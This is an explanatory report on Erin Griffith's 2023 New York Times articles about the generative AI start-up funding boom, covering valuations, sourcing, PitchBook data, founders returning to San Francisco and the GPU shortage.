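# Erin Griffith's New York Times Reporting on the 2023 AI Start-up Funding Frenzy

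## Erin Griffith's beat and how start-up funding works

In 2023 Erin Griffith, who covers start-ups and venture capital for The New York Times, published articles about the surge of investment in generative AI companies, whose software produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI laboratory, had released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and investors spent the following year competing for shares in companies that promised similar products. Griffith wrote several of the articles with Cade Metz, a Times colleague who reports on AI.

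The articles are a useful record of the boom because they are dated and report prices, forecasts and doubts from before anyone could tell which companies would last. The record has gaps, because other outlets, including The Information and the Financial Times, first reported some of the biggest deals, and a reporter on this beat hears mostly from people who are buying or selling shares.

### Griffith before 2023

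Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. Griffith had written about these firms for years before ChatGPT. At Fortune magazine she wrote Term Sheet, a daily newsletter about venture capital and private equity, and a column called "Boom with a View". The column won a National Headliner award in 2016 and an honorable mention from a society of business journalists in 2017, according to *Erin Griffith*, a profile from the technology conference HumanX. She also co-wrote a 2015 Fortune cover story on "unicorns", private start-ups valued at $1 billion or more, when the word was still fairly new.

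Griffith moved to Wired in 2017 and to the Times a year later. Roush (2018), in *NY Times hires Griffith to cover start-ups and VC*, reprinted the newspaper's announcement of 12 June 2018 that she would start in San Francisco the next month. Her new editors expected some of the largest start-ups to go public soon and wanted someone to watch how the founders and their investors behaved.

By then Griffith had covered one round of talk about a tech bubble, and had got part of it wrong. *Once Unicorns, Now Zombies* (Griffith, 2017), a Term Sheet item of 25 April 2017, described the bubble debate as a media cycle with predictable stages. She wrote that the press had reached the "Apocalyptic Metaphor stage". The Wall Street Journal had just reported on a series of start-up layoffs and closures, and an investor had compared the companies to the walking dead.

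She pointed out that the fear was old. Two years earlier Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, had predicted "dead unicorns" by the end of 2015, and the investor Marc Andreessen had warned that many start-ups would "vaporize". Many founders responded by raising more money than they needed while they still could. Griffith had told them to do the same: "If you want money, raise it now." In 2017 she quoted that line and added "How wrong I was", because the easy money had lasted another full year.

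By the time Griffith wrote, the consequences of the boom seemed to be arriving. Of 294 start-ups that had each raised more than $50 million when funding was easy to get, 216 were still private and had announced no new funding since, though Griffith noted that some might have raised money quietly. A funding round usually has to last about 18 months, so many of those companies now had to raise again, turn a profit, go public or find a buyer. The episode is a reason to be cautious about bubble forecasts, because the skeptics had a point about weak companies but were bad at predicting when the boom would end.

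### How a start-up raises money

A new company usually has costs long before it has revenue, and it covers them by selling shares to investors. The first sizeable sale is called the seed round, and it often happens before the company has a product. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Reuters' *Venture capitalists race to land next AI deal on Big Tech's turf* (2023) described an extreme case in which venture capitalists courted Dust, a two-person Paris start-up, in December 2022 and January 2023, before it legally existed as a company.

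Each round goes through roughly the same steps. The founders pitch to several firms at once. A firm that wants to invest sends a term sheet, a written offer that sets out the price and conditions. Most of a term sheet is not legally binding, but once the founders sign one, they normally stop talking to rival bidders for a few weeks. Lawyers then check the company's affairs and draw up the contracts before the firm sends the money.

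The price in the term sheet is a valuation of the whole company. The pre-money valuation is what the two sides agree the company is worth before the investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new cash. The investor's share of the company is the investment divided by the post-money valuation.

The founders and staff of an invented start-up hold all 8 million of its shares. A venture firm offers $4 million at a pre-money valuation of $16 million, or $2 a share. The company issues 2 million new shares to the firm, which then owns 2 million of the 10 million total. A year later the company is fashionable, and a second firm invests $15 million at a pre-money valuation of $60 million.

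| | Seed round | Series A, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $16 million | $60 million |
| New money | $4 million | $15 million |
| Post-money valuation | $20 million | $75 million |
| Price per share | $2 | $6 |
| New shares | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| New investor's share of the company | 20% | 20% |

The seed investor's stake has shrunk from 20 percent to 16 percent because there are now 12.5 million shares, but its value on paper has tripled to $12 million. The founders and staff own 64 percent, worth $48 million on paper. All of this can happen before the company has sold a product. One firm agreed to pay $6 a share for a fifth of the company, and the other shares are valued at the same price.

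The $75 million can mislead because venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. If the invented company flops and a larger one buys it for $19 million, the two investors would, on ordinary terms, take back their $4 million and $15 million. The founders, whose shares were worth $48 million on paper, would get nothing.

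Some share sales raise no money for the company. In a tender offer, employees and other shareholders sell shares they already own and keep the proceeds. The sale still produces a headline valuation, calculated by multiplying the price per share by the total number of shares. A report that investors have "valued" a start-up at a huge sum therefore does not necessarily mean that the start-up has received any cash.

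Mixing up the two valuations also gives the wrong figure for an investor's stake. An investment of $4 million buys 20 percent of a company at a $20 million post-money valuation, but a little under 17 percent at a $20 million pre-money valuation. News reports often omit which valuation is being used.

### Why the sources have no names

Unlike a company listed on a stock exchange, a private American start-up doesn't have to publish its accounts and has no public share price. It generally files a short notice with the securities regulator when it sells shares to investors, but the notice gives the amount raised and not the valuation. The people in the deal have usually promised to keep the terms confidential, so reporters tend to attribute the valuation with a phrase like "two people with knowledge of the matter said".

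The unnamed sources could be founders, employees, lawyers, or investors who won or lost the deal. Most have an interest in what valuation gets reported. A founder who is still negotiating may want rival firms to hear that the price is rising, and a higher valuation makes an existing shareholder look smarter. The Times's rules treat unnamed sources as a last resort and require an editor to know who they are, which helps prevent reporters from making them up. The rules are less effective when a real source knows only part of the deal or describes terms that change the following week.

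Careful reports at least show how many sources support each claim. Three sources told Reuters that Dust turned down the investment firm Coatue, and two of them said Sequoia Capital won the deal.

Reported funding figures can conflict, as they did for Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. In late January 2023, Griffith and Metz reported that it was close to raising about $300 million. A week later, Fortune (2023) cited the Times for a valuation of roughly $5 billion and the Financial Times for the news that Google was paying $300 million for about 10 percent of the company. These figures don't fit one ordinary share sale, because paying $300 million for 10 percent implies a valuation of $3 billion, and at $5 billion the same sum buys only 6 percent. Google may have bought earlier at a lower price, but readers of the news had no way to check.

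In March, Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, for The Information, that the venture firm Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment in Anthropic. Axios (2023) repeated the $4.1 billion valuation without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. It put Google's earlier investment at $400 million for the same 10 percent.

If the January and March reports concern the same round, as they appear to, the first valuation was 14 to 22 percent too high, depending on whether the $4.1 billion already included the new $300 million. That is a tolerable error for a deal still under negotiation, and the first report was right about the deal's existence, the rough size of the investment and the direction of prices. Leaked valuations are accurate enough to distinguish a $4 billion company from a $400 million one, but they are a poor basis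 for finer comparisons.

### The market at the end of 2022

The AI rush started during a slump. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 4 percent during 2022, and the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, lost about a third of its value. Higher rates hurt start-ups in particular because nearly all the profits they hoped to make were years away, and investors could now earn a decent return on government bonds in the meantime.

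Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut jobs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off 11,000 people in November. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy the same month, and Sequoia, one of the best-known venture firms, wrote off its FTX investment of more than $200 million.

The United States had roughly 70 initial public offerings in 2022, down from nearly 400 the year before. The drop mattered a great deal to venture firms, because they and the pension funds and endowments that invest in them get cash only when a start-up lists its shares or finds a buyer. Many firms still had money to invest from large funds they had raised in the good years, but they lacked a convincing place to put it.

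Generative AI filled the gap. In October 2022 Jasper, whose software wrote marketing copy using OpenAI's models, raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. The same month Stability AI, which had backed the free image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million at a $1 billion valuation. If both valuations were post-money, Jasper sold about 8 percent of itself and Stability AI about 10 percent. Both companies were now unicorns, some six weeks before ChatGPT came out.

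People who followed venture capital closely noticed at once. *Generative AI Startups Are Burning White Hot*, an issue of the journalist Eric Newcomer's newsletter, Newcomer, from that autumn, included the line "Goodbye Web3. Hello, generative AI." Web3, a set of internet services built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies, was what investors had been excited about before. The newsletter mentioned that The Information was already writing about investors' "FOMO", or fear of missing out.

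That fear has some logic behind it, because most of a venture firm's investments return little and one or two big winners have to pay for the rest. Missing the next Google, whose profit would have made the whole fund a success, costs a firm far more than the money it loses on a failed start-up. So when a new technology might produce such a winner, firms will accept high prices and thin evidence, though this doesn't mean they are right about the technology.

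Much of the early enthusiasm also came from people with money at stake. In the week Newcomer described, Sequoia published a map of promising generative AI start-ups, and Coatue, which had two of them in its portfolio, published a white paper. The investor Elad Gil argued in an essay that large, established technology companies would capture a good amount of the value, but that start-ups would get a bigger share than in the previous wave of AI. Gil may well have been right, but as a start-up investor he was likely to hold that view anyway.

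Investors were already keen on generative AI, and ChatGPT then made them much keener. In April, Fortune (2023) published figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. The median pre-money valuation of generative AI companies raising money rose from $42.5 million in 2022 to $90 million in the first three months of 2023. The second figure is based on only nine deals, so a couple of different companies in the sample could have changed it a lot. The increase is consistent with other reporting from the time, but nine deals are too few to establish its size.

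### The eight articles

These are Griffith's main pieces on the boom and its surroundings in 2023. Where the list gives no co-author, she wrote the article alone.

- **7 January**, with Cade Metz: "A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom", on investors turning to generative AI during the slump.
- **27 January**, with Cade Metz: "Anthropic Said to Be Closing In on $300 Million in New A.I. Funding".
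- **Mid-March**, with Cade Metz: "'Let 1,000 Flowers Bloom': A.I. Funding Frenzy Escalates", on what the opening sentence, as carried by Techmeme's *A look at the rapid surge of investor interest in AI startups* (2023), called a "full-blown mania".
- **3 May**: "My Weekend With an Emotional Support A.I. Companion", on Pi, a chatbot from the start-up Inflection AI.
- **June**: "They Fled San Francisco. The A.I. Boom Pulled Them Back."
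- **16 August**: "The Desperate Hunt for the A.I. Boom's Most Indispensable Prize", on the shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.
- **9 November**, with Tripp Mickle: "Silicon Valley's Big, Bold Sci-Fi Bet", as the headline began, on the start-up Humane and its wearable AI pin.
- **7 December**: "From Unicorns to Zombies: Tech Start-Ups Run Out of Time and Money", on failures among companies from the previous boom, under a headline close to the one from 2017.

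## January to March 2023: investors rush into generative AI

Five weeks after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was in talks over a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion, more than twice its 2021 valuation. Griffith and Metz (2023) reported this in *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom*, citing two people with knowledge of the discussions, and credited The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the $29 billion figure.

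The sale was a tender offer, so the money would go to employees and not to OpenAI. The possible buyers were the venture firms Thrive Capital and Founders Fund. The sale could total $300 million, depending on how many employees agreed to sell. The $29 billion valuation would therefore be based on the sale of about 1 percent of the company.

The article also mentioned that OpenAI was discussing further investment with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft committed another $10 billion before the end of January. That was more than 30 times the size of the tender offer, and the money was for OpenAI itself rather than its existing shareholders.

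Smaller companies were turning investors away. Eugenia Kuyda, who runs the chatbot company Replika, said more than 30 venture firms had contacted her. She took their calls but declined their money because Replika was already profitable. She compared herself to a passenger who had arrived at the airport a week early and was now watching the flight board.

Sharif Shameem built Lexica, a searchable database of Stable Diffusion images, in August 2022. It quickly reached a million users, and within a few weeks he had raised $5 million for it. Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that had specialized in AI for five years, had just launched a $550 million fund. Jordan Jacobs, a partner there, said people had thought the firm "nuts" for four and a half years and "geniuses" for the past six months. By his account, opinion changed in the summer of 2022, well before ChatGPT's release.

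### How much investors spent in 2022

Griffith and Metz cited PitchBook data showing that investors put at least $1.37 billion into generative AI companies in 2022, across 78 deals, almost as much as in the previous five years combined. The Jasper and Stability AI rounds made up about a sixth of the 2022 total.

The Wall Street Journal's *Enterprise Startups Race to Cash In on ChatGPT Mania* (2023) still reported roughly the same total on 6 March. The newspaper later put the 2022 figure at $4.5 billion, also citing PitchBook.

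*Vertical Snapshot*, a PitchBook report of 22 March (Burke and Javaheri, 2023), is the source of the larger number. It also shows that PitchBook had changed which companies it counted, which probably explains the difference. The earlier list covered only start-ups whose core business had been generative AI from the beginning, plus developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products run on) that already had a model on the market. The new list added suppliers of tools and data, and older companies that were rebuilding their products around the technology.

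The old rule probably also excluded Anthropic and Inflection AI, neither of which had a product on sale in 2022. Together they raised $845 million that year, more than a quarter of the gap between the two totals.

The trend also depends on which list is used. eMarketer's *Generative AI funding exploded over the past 2 years* gave the comparison with 2021 for the narrow list.

| PitchBook's list | Invested in 2021 | Invested in 2022 | Deals in 2021 | Deals in 2022 |
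|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (January 2023) | about $1.1 billion | $1.37 billion | 85 | 78 |
| Wide (March 2023) | $4.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 262 | 269 |

Investment rose 27 percent in 2022 on the narrow list but fell about 6 percent on the wide list, where the year's total was only about half of what investors had spent in the previous four years. Griffith and Metz's line about the previous five years was accurate for the data they had, but it was weak evidence of a surge.

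PitchBook kept adding companies to its list, which had more than doubled to over 1,500 by November 2023, according to *Generative AI VC Trends* (Burke, 2023). A growth rate in that report implies about $6.6 billion for 2022. None of these 2022 totals reflects much of the reaction to ChatGPT, which came out with a month of that year left.

### Anthropic's price

In their 27 January story, *Anthropic Said to Be Closing In on $300 Million*, Griffith and Metz cited two people with knowledge of the matter for Anthropic's valuation of roughly $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rivals Anthropic AI and Character AI reportedly chasing megabuck funding rounds* (2023).

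The Information reported in March that the round valued the company at $4.1 billion before the investment. The post-money valuation was therefore $4.4 billion, and the new investors got just under 7 percent of the company. If the sources for the January figure also meant a post-money valuation, that figure was off by about 14 percent, the low end of the possible range.

Burke and Javaheri listed a $580 million Anthropic round from April 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX, at a post-money valuation of $4.0 billion. Surprisingly, Anthropic's valuation had hardly changed eleven months later, even though Google had invested up to $400 million in between. If Google held 10 percent by March, as news outlets reported, everyone else's shares were worth about $3.7 billion, about 8 percent less than in April 2022.

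PitchBook's figure is for a private deal and may be off, but it suggests that Anthropic's valuation did not soar in its early 2023 funding round, the most prominent of that period after OpenAI's. Anthropic instead kept a boom-time valuation through the slump, despite having very little revenue.

### A hundred million dollars for four people

Valuations rose fastest for start-ups that had only just formed. The mid-March article, which the blogger Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason the Generative AI Venture Investment Frenzy Is Escalating*, opens with four researchers who had left Google to start Mobius AI. They weren't sure what their product would be, beyond software that generated photos and videos. Within about a week, Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures made an offer that valued Mobius at around $100 million, according to three people familiar with the matter. Other investors then urged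 the founders to take their money too.

Burke later reported that generative AI companies at the seed stage or earlier had a median pre-money valuation of $14.6 million in 2023 up to mid-October. Mobius's valuation was roughly seven times that, an outlier even in this market, but it was not the only unusual deal. Clark had reported in *A New Bubble Is Forming for AI Startups* that Thrive Capital gave $8 million to two founders who hadn't yet named their business.

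Griffith and Metz also reported that Dust was close to raising $5 million at a valuation of $30 million to $40 million, in a round led by Sequoia. Perplexity AI, whose founders came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, was raising $20 million to $25 million at a valuation of about $150 million, in a round led by the venture firm NEA. The article didn't specify whether the valuations included the new money, so readers can work out only roughly how much of each company the investors were buying.

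| | New money | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money | Share sold, if pre-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, Sequoia's offer | $5 million | $30–40 million | 12.5–16.7% | 11.1–14.3% |
| Dust, at twice that valuation | $5 million | $60–80 million | 6.3–8.3% | 5.9–7.7% |
| Perplexity AI | $20–25 million | about $150 million | 13.3–16.7% | 11.8–14.3% |

The middle row is based on one source's statement that rival term sheets for Dust went as high as twice Sequoia's price. It assumes that the rivals also offered $5 million. If so, Dust's founders sold about twice as much of their company as they had to, presumably because they wanted Sequoia. About twelve days later, Reuters backed up the main facts, including the $5 million, but gave no valuation. Its unnamed sources could also have been the same people.

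Clark had earlier reported that Perplexity was raising $15 million, so either the round grew or the first figure was low. The article also cited one source for an investment by the venture firm Benchmark in LangChain, which helps other companies build AI into their products, but gave no figures. Griffith and Metz acknowledged that Business Insider, The Information and Newcomer had already reported parts of these deals.

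Y Combinator trains and funds very young start-ups. At least 50 of the 218 companies in its group at the time, or 23 percent, were working on generative AI. The count came from Truewind, an AI bookkeeping company that was in the group and about to pitch to investors.

Mike Volpi of Index Ventures estimated that a start-up needed at least $500 million to develop its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A week later, Burke and Javaheri argued almost the opposite, writing that training costs were falling and that the Israeli company AI21 Labs had trained a competitive language model after raising only $35 million.

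The two estimates cover different costs, since a company also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the computing its customers use. Volpi sat on the board of Cohere, which had raised $170 million by the end of 2022 and was already selling access to its own language models, so his figure makes more sense as the cost of competing with OpenAI than as the cost of building a model. The figure also suited his interests as a director, because Cohere would soon need more money.

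### How far the boom reached

Silicon Valley Bank, which many start-ups used, failed on 10 March, a few days before the article came out. Investors expected start-up funding in general to suffer, and it was already poor for most companies.

*How much are generative A.I. startups really worth* (Sraders, 2023), the Fortune article that was the source of the nine-deal median of $90 million, also described AI companies whose valuations had fallen. Dataiku, which sells data analysis software, had raised money at a valuation of $3.7 billion, down from $4.7 billion. Iguazio had sold for $50 million after being valued at over $167 million. Venture funding across AI and machine learning had dropped 34.9 percent in 2022.

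Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed Venture Partners told Sraders that new companies were closing seed and Series A rounds at "twice the valuation you normally would see". Some founders were raising $10 million or $20 million at the seed stage with no product or customers. Investors told Reuters that Series A deals, which once took up to six weeks, now took several days, and that one founder had 10 competing offers.

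Carta, which keeps shareholder records for start-ups, has data on far more than nine deals. AI companies on its platform took 27 percent of all Series A money in the first quarter of 2023, up from 10 percent the quarter before. Their fundraising grew 58 percent, to $754 million, while everyone else's fell 54 percent. Even if AI companies had raised no more than in the previous quarter, their share would have nearly doubled, so about half of the increase in their share came from the drop in funding for other companies.

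### The internet, the iPhone and 2021

Investors and founders mostly compared the moment to the arrival of earlier technologies that had made people rich. Lonne Jaffe of Insight Partners told Griffith and Metz that it felt "like the early launch of the internet". Niko Bonatsos of the venture firm General Catalyst called it the new version of the shift to mobile phones and added, "Maybe bigger, too." Shameem likened it to the arrival of the iPhone and mobile apps.

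All of them stood to gain if others agreed. Shameem had just raised $5 million for Lexica. Bonatsos and Jaffe were start-up investors, and Jaffe's firm had led Jasper's $125 million round and was urging most of its companies to consider adding generative AI. Sequoia's investors had written that the technology could generate "trillions of dollars of economic value", and, according to PitchBook, the firm had made 20 investments in the field since 2018.

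The comparisons could be right about the technology and still mislead investors. The internet changed almost every business, but many of the companies that investors rushed into in the late 1990s went bust, and the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002. Start-ups fared better in the shift to mobile phones, though Apple and Google controlled the app stores and took a cut of sales.

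David Beisel of NextView Ventures, which had several AI companies in its portfolio, cited the web browser and social networking to Sraders as precedents. He also gave a reason for paying too much. An investor who backed an early social network such as Friendster might not have made money on it, he said, but the reputation helped the investor get into the next deal.

In March, Griffith and Metz wrote that AI valuations were soaring beyond those of 2021's "everything bubble", when very low interest rates had pushed up the price of nearly every risky investment. They gave no average valuations to support this. Mobius's valuation fits the description well, but Anthropic's doesn't.

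### The case against the start-ups

The main skeptic in the January article was Michael Dempsey, an investor at the venture firm Compound. He thought the enthusiasm had a lot to do with the slump before it. After the crypto crash, layoffs and falling share prices, he said, there was a lull, and then everyone got excited about AI. "People need something to tell their investors or themselves," he said. On this view, venture firms would have seized on some new trend in early 2023 whether or not the technology was ready.

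Dempsey also said that many teams pitching themselves as AI companies "don't have any A.I. competency". He gave no names or numbers, so nobody can check the claim directly. Samir Kaul of Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, shared the concern. He told Reuters that a "herd mentality" would get lackluster companies funded, and that their failure would give a promising field "a black eye".

Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures told Griffith and Metz that the advances in AI didn't translate into opportunities for start-ups, and that the best way to invest was to buy shares in the big listed technology companies. He expected those companies to take "the absolute vast majority of the spoils".

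The case for this was good in March 2023. If Volpi's $500 million estimate was roughly right, few start-ups could afford to build a model, while Microsoft and Google could pay for one out of their profits. They also already had the customers, and had just previewed versions of Word and Google Docs that would draft marketing copy, which was Jasper's business. A Jasper executive told Reuters that the company's software was better at keeping to a client's brand, but that was a fairly weak advantage over a feature in a program the client already owned.

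The January article gave the best counterargument, which was that start-ups could move first because Google and Meta were reluctant to release generative tools. These tools often produced misinformation, hate speech and biased images, and companies with famous brands had more to lose. The start-ups' advantage shrank quickly, because in February Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

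Gupta argued that a few model developers could become as dominant as Amazon, Microsoft and Google were in cloud computing, though he expected "a lot of money" to be lost along the way. Start-ups and incumbents were also less separate than Lessin suggested. Microsoft had a large financial interest in OpenAI and Google had a stake in Anthropic, so anyone who bought shares in either company would indirectly own a little of a start-up too.

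Lessin's advice deserves some extra weight because it ran against his own business. People who follow it have no need of a venture capitalist.

### Who got to speak

The two long articles quote or paraphrase 12 people by name. Eight invest in start-ups, counting John Somorjai, who ran the venture arm of the software company Salesforce. Three run start-ups, and the other, Phil Blunsom, was head of science at Cohere. None is an independent academic, regulator or artist.

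If venture investors count as industry, everyone quoted in the two articles worked in the commercial technology industry. That is lopsided even for the Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in that industry. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's summary of the same study, put civil society organizations at 6 percent.

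Other news outlets show the same pattern. Nielsen reviewed research on AI news in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value.

It would be unfair to hold an article about venture deals to the same standard as general AI coverage, since the people who know about the deals are the ones making them. The articles' omission of customers matters more, because investors were paying these prices on the theory that somebody would eventually buy the products. Neither article quotes anyone who had bought one or gives a start-up's revenue.

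These articles did more than repeat the claims of interested parties. They included serious objections from Dempsey and Lessin, and the March article ended with Lessin. Griffith and Metz disclosed that Volpi sat on Cohere's board and that Truewind was in the Y Combinator group counted in the article. Readers learned of Salesforce's new $250 million fund for AI start-ups just before Somorjai called such companies "the next trillion-dollar opportunities in software". SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) listed Anthropic, Cohere and You.com, a search engine, among the fund's first investments.

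The January article was less careful about disclosing investors' interests. It reported Jasper's $125 million round and quoted Jaffe without mentioning that his firm had led the round. It also named You.com as a company deluged with investor interest and quoted Jacobs, whom Reuters identified in March as one of You.com's backers. A few words on each investor's ties to these companies would have helped readers judge the enthusiasm.

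The articles said little about the harms of generative AI. The January article raised the question of whether companies needed permission to use the data that trained their models, but quoted no lawyer or artist on it, and it mentioned toxic output mainly as the reason Google and Meta were holding back. The March article came closest to discussing harms when it described a comic video, shown at a technology conference in Los Angeles, in which a venture capitalist confidently read out a ChatGPT speech full of mistakes. The article named Stability AI as one of the few breakout generative AI start-ups but didn't mention that the company was facing copyright lawsuits.

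## May to December 2023: chips, San Francisco and failing start-ups

From May, Griffith wrote less about individual deals and more about the effects of the investment. She reported on founders moving back to San Francisco, start-ups hunting for chips and two of the products that investors had funded. In December she wrote about companies that had not benefited from the AI boom.

### Founders return to San Francisco

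Doug Fulop and Jessie Fischer left San Francisco in 2022 for a large house in Bend, Oregon, close to skiing and mountain biking. Both were starting AI companies and needed co-founders. After too many eight-hour drives back for hackathons and meetings, they decided to return to the Bay Area when their lease ended in August. In *They Fled San Francisco. The AI Boom Pulled Them Back*, Griffith (2023) described them as part of a growing group of "boomerang entrepreneurs".

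They mostly missed being around other people. Founders were sharing "hacker houses" in the Hayes Valley neighborhood, which Fortune (2023) was already calling by its nickname, "Cerebral Valley", in January. In March, 200 people joined an "emergency hackathon" days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models, called a networking event at short notice, and more than 5,000 people came. One speaker series for engineers looking for jobs had over 2,000 applicants for 120 places.

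Founders of older companies came back too. Brex, a financial technology start-up, had closed its 250-person San Francisco office early in the pandemic, and its founders had moved to Los Angeles. One of them, Henrique Dubugras, returned in May because he felt he was missing the conversations about AI. The city still had empty buildings, and Brex's new, smaller office cost a quarter of the rent it had paid before the pandemic.

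Griffith gave no count of the people who had moved back, and some of those she quoted had a stake in the story. Two organized the events, and a third, Garry Tan, ran Y Combinator, which was encouraging its start-ups to move to the city. The investment data does support her, though. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) recorded a 41 percent rise in Silicon Valley AI funding in the first quarter, to $2.4 billion, while the U.S. total fell 27 percent.

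The return did little for laid-off tech workers at first. A newcomer told Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, that there was "a lot of hype, but there actually aren't a lot of jobs", because most of the arrivals wanted to start companies. The jobs came later, and by August 2026 Hong (2026) reported in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* that the boom had brought in workers faster than the housing market could absorb them.

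### One deal in the $10.7 billion

Griffith cited PitchBook data to show what was drawing people back. Investors had announced $10.7 billion in funding for generative AI start-ups in the first three months of 2023, thirteen times as much as a year earlier. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI made up nearly all of it.

PitchBook (2023) had published the breakdown in April. Investors had completed 46 deals worth about $1.7 billion and had announced, but not completed, another $10.68 billion. Microsoft's investment is larger than the first figure, so it must be part of the second, where it makes up 94 percent. Burke (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report*, put generative AI funding for the quarter at $12.7 billion and said this included OpenAI.

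Griffith's word "announced" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that she was describing one investor and one company. Her thirteenfold increase implies about $820 million in the first quarter of 2022. Without Microsoft, but with the completed deals added back, the 2023 figure was between $2.4 billion and $2.7 billion. If PitchBook counted both years the same way, generative AI funding roughly tripled, which is still a boom and is more believable than a thirteenfold increase.

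Funding for AI companies overall was weaker. Burke counted $22.7 billion in the first quarter, up 43 percent from the previous quarter, but without OpenAI the total would have fallen about 20 percent. CB Insights excluded the Microsoft deal and counted $5.4 billion, the lowest quarterly total since early 2018.

Crunchbase, another company that tracks start-up investment, recorded $78.5 billion for AI companies in 2021, $45.2 billion in 2022 and $49.8 billion in 2023, according to Intelligent CIO APAC, a trade magazine. AI Impacts (2023), a research group that also used Crunchbase data, traced a spike in January 2023 to Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Without that deal, AI funding would have fallen about 12 percent in 2023.

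The 2021 peak is hard to compare with later years because "AI company" was a loose label. AI Impacts sampled ten companies from the data and got the impression that many used fairly unsophisticated technology or didn't depend on AI for their main business. So some of the fall after 2021 was a fall in ordinary software funding.

By the third quarter, AI funding was growing again. McBride (2023), in *AI hype sends funding for the sector's startups soaring to $17.9 billion*, reported a rise of 27 percent, or about $3.8 billion, from a year earlier, though the total was still lower than two years before. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September, which would explain the whole increase if PitchBook's total included the full sum.

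A few companies kept taking most of the money. In May, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dominate generative AI funding* (2023) reported that the two companies accounted for four of the year's ten largest AI deals. Burke found in November that investors had committed $23.2 billion to generative AI since January, but only $7.9 billion of it in ordinary venture rounds. PitchBook estimated the full-year total at about $27 billion, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied $18 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023).

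The venture capitalists in Griffith's spring articles took part in the boom but were not its main funders. Ordinary venture investment was on course only to match its 2021 level, according to Burke's figures. But the prices these investors paid rose sharply, with the median pre-money valuation of late-stage generative AI companies up 171.7 percent, to $250 million.

### The hunt for chips

Much of this money went on computing. Griffith's August article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, explained why having the money was not enough.

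GPUs suit AI work because they can do many calculations at once. A start-up that buys its own also needs a data center, servers and specialized networking equipment to connect them. Most start-ups avoid that expense by renting computing power over the internet from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which buy the chips in bulk, mostly from Nvidia.

After ChatGPT, demand for Nvidia's chips rose much faster than the company's output. The cloud companies put customers on waiting lists, some almost a year long. *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*, by Holmes and Gardizy, found the same problem through interviews with the cloud companies and their customers, some of whom had waited months.

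Jean Paoli's start-up, Docugami, used AI to analyze documents. He called everyone he knew who might have chips, tried to make the software need fewer of them, and had two scientists repurpose old video gaming chips. He also considered taking GPUs away from research to keep the product running. Docugami eventually got computing power through Access, a federal program run by the National Science Foundation, which had given the company a grant before.

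Eric Jonas, who had left the University of Chicago to start a drug discovery company, wanted only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 384 chip-hours in each session would have cost about $1,150. He could presumably have paid that, but he told Griffith "there is literally no capacity", and he was asking friends at equipment vendors and stock trading firms for spare chips.

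Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski tried to fill this gap with the San Francisco Compute Group. After hundreds of emails, they announced in July that they had secured 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for eight groups the size of Jonas's at once. They said they would rent the chips out in small amounts so that start-ups could avoid multiyear commitments. The chips were still about a month away, and the founders wouldn't name the supplier in case someone else bought them first.

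To pay for the project, they planned to borrow $25 million with the chips as collateral. That is about $49,000 per chip, so the loan probably covered more than the chips. A lender would have to believe that used H100s would keep much of their value, which depended partly on the shortage lasting.

Index Ventures, one of the firms that had bid for Mobius in the spring, offered its youngest companies free access to H100s and older A100 chips through a partnership with Oracle. Its start-ups had been facing waits of up to nine months for chips. The program gave Index something to offer founders besides money, though only two companies were set to use it when Griffith wrote.

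In June, Inflection AI announced that it had acquired 22,000 H100s, 43 times as many as the San Francisco Compute Group had, and had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, told Griffith that the company would spend at least 95 percent of the money on GPUs. That is more than $1.2 billion, some of which would go back to Nvidia, the maker of the chips.

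The shortage helped the incumbents because they bought enough chips to matter to Nvidia and owned the clouds that start-ups were waiting to use. A cloud company also had good reason to favor a customer that could promise years of spending over one that wanted 64 chips for an afternoon. Conrad, who had a rental service to promote, said of the need for projects like his, "Otherwise, the incumbents all win." Sam Lessin had reached a similar conclusion in March.

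The incumbents could also invest in start-ups with computing power instead of cash. Burke described "round-trip deals" in which a corporation invests and the start-up commits to using its cloud. The corporation gets shares and a customer, and an ordinary venture firm can't match the offer. Deals with corporate investors made up 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI in 2023 up to mid-October, up from 41.2 percent in 2022, although they were only about a quarter of the deals.

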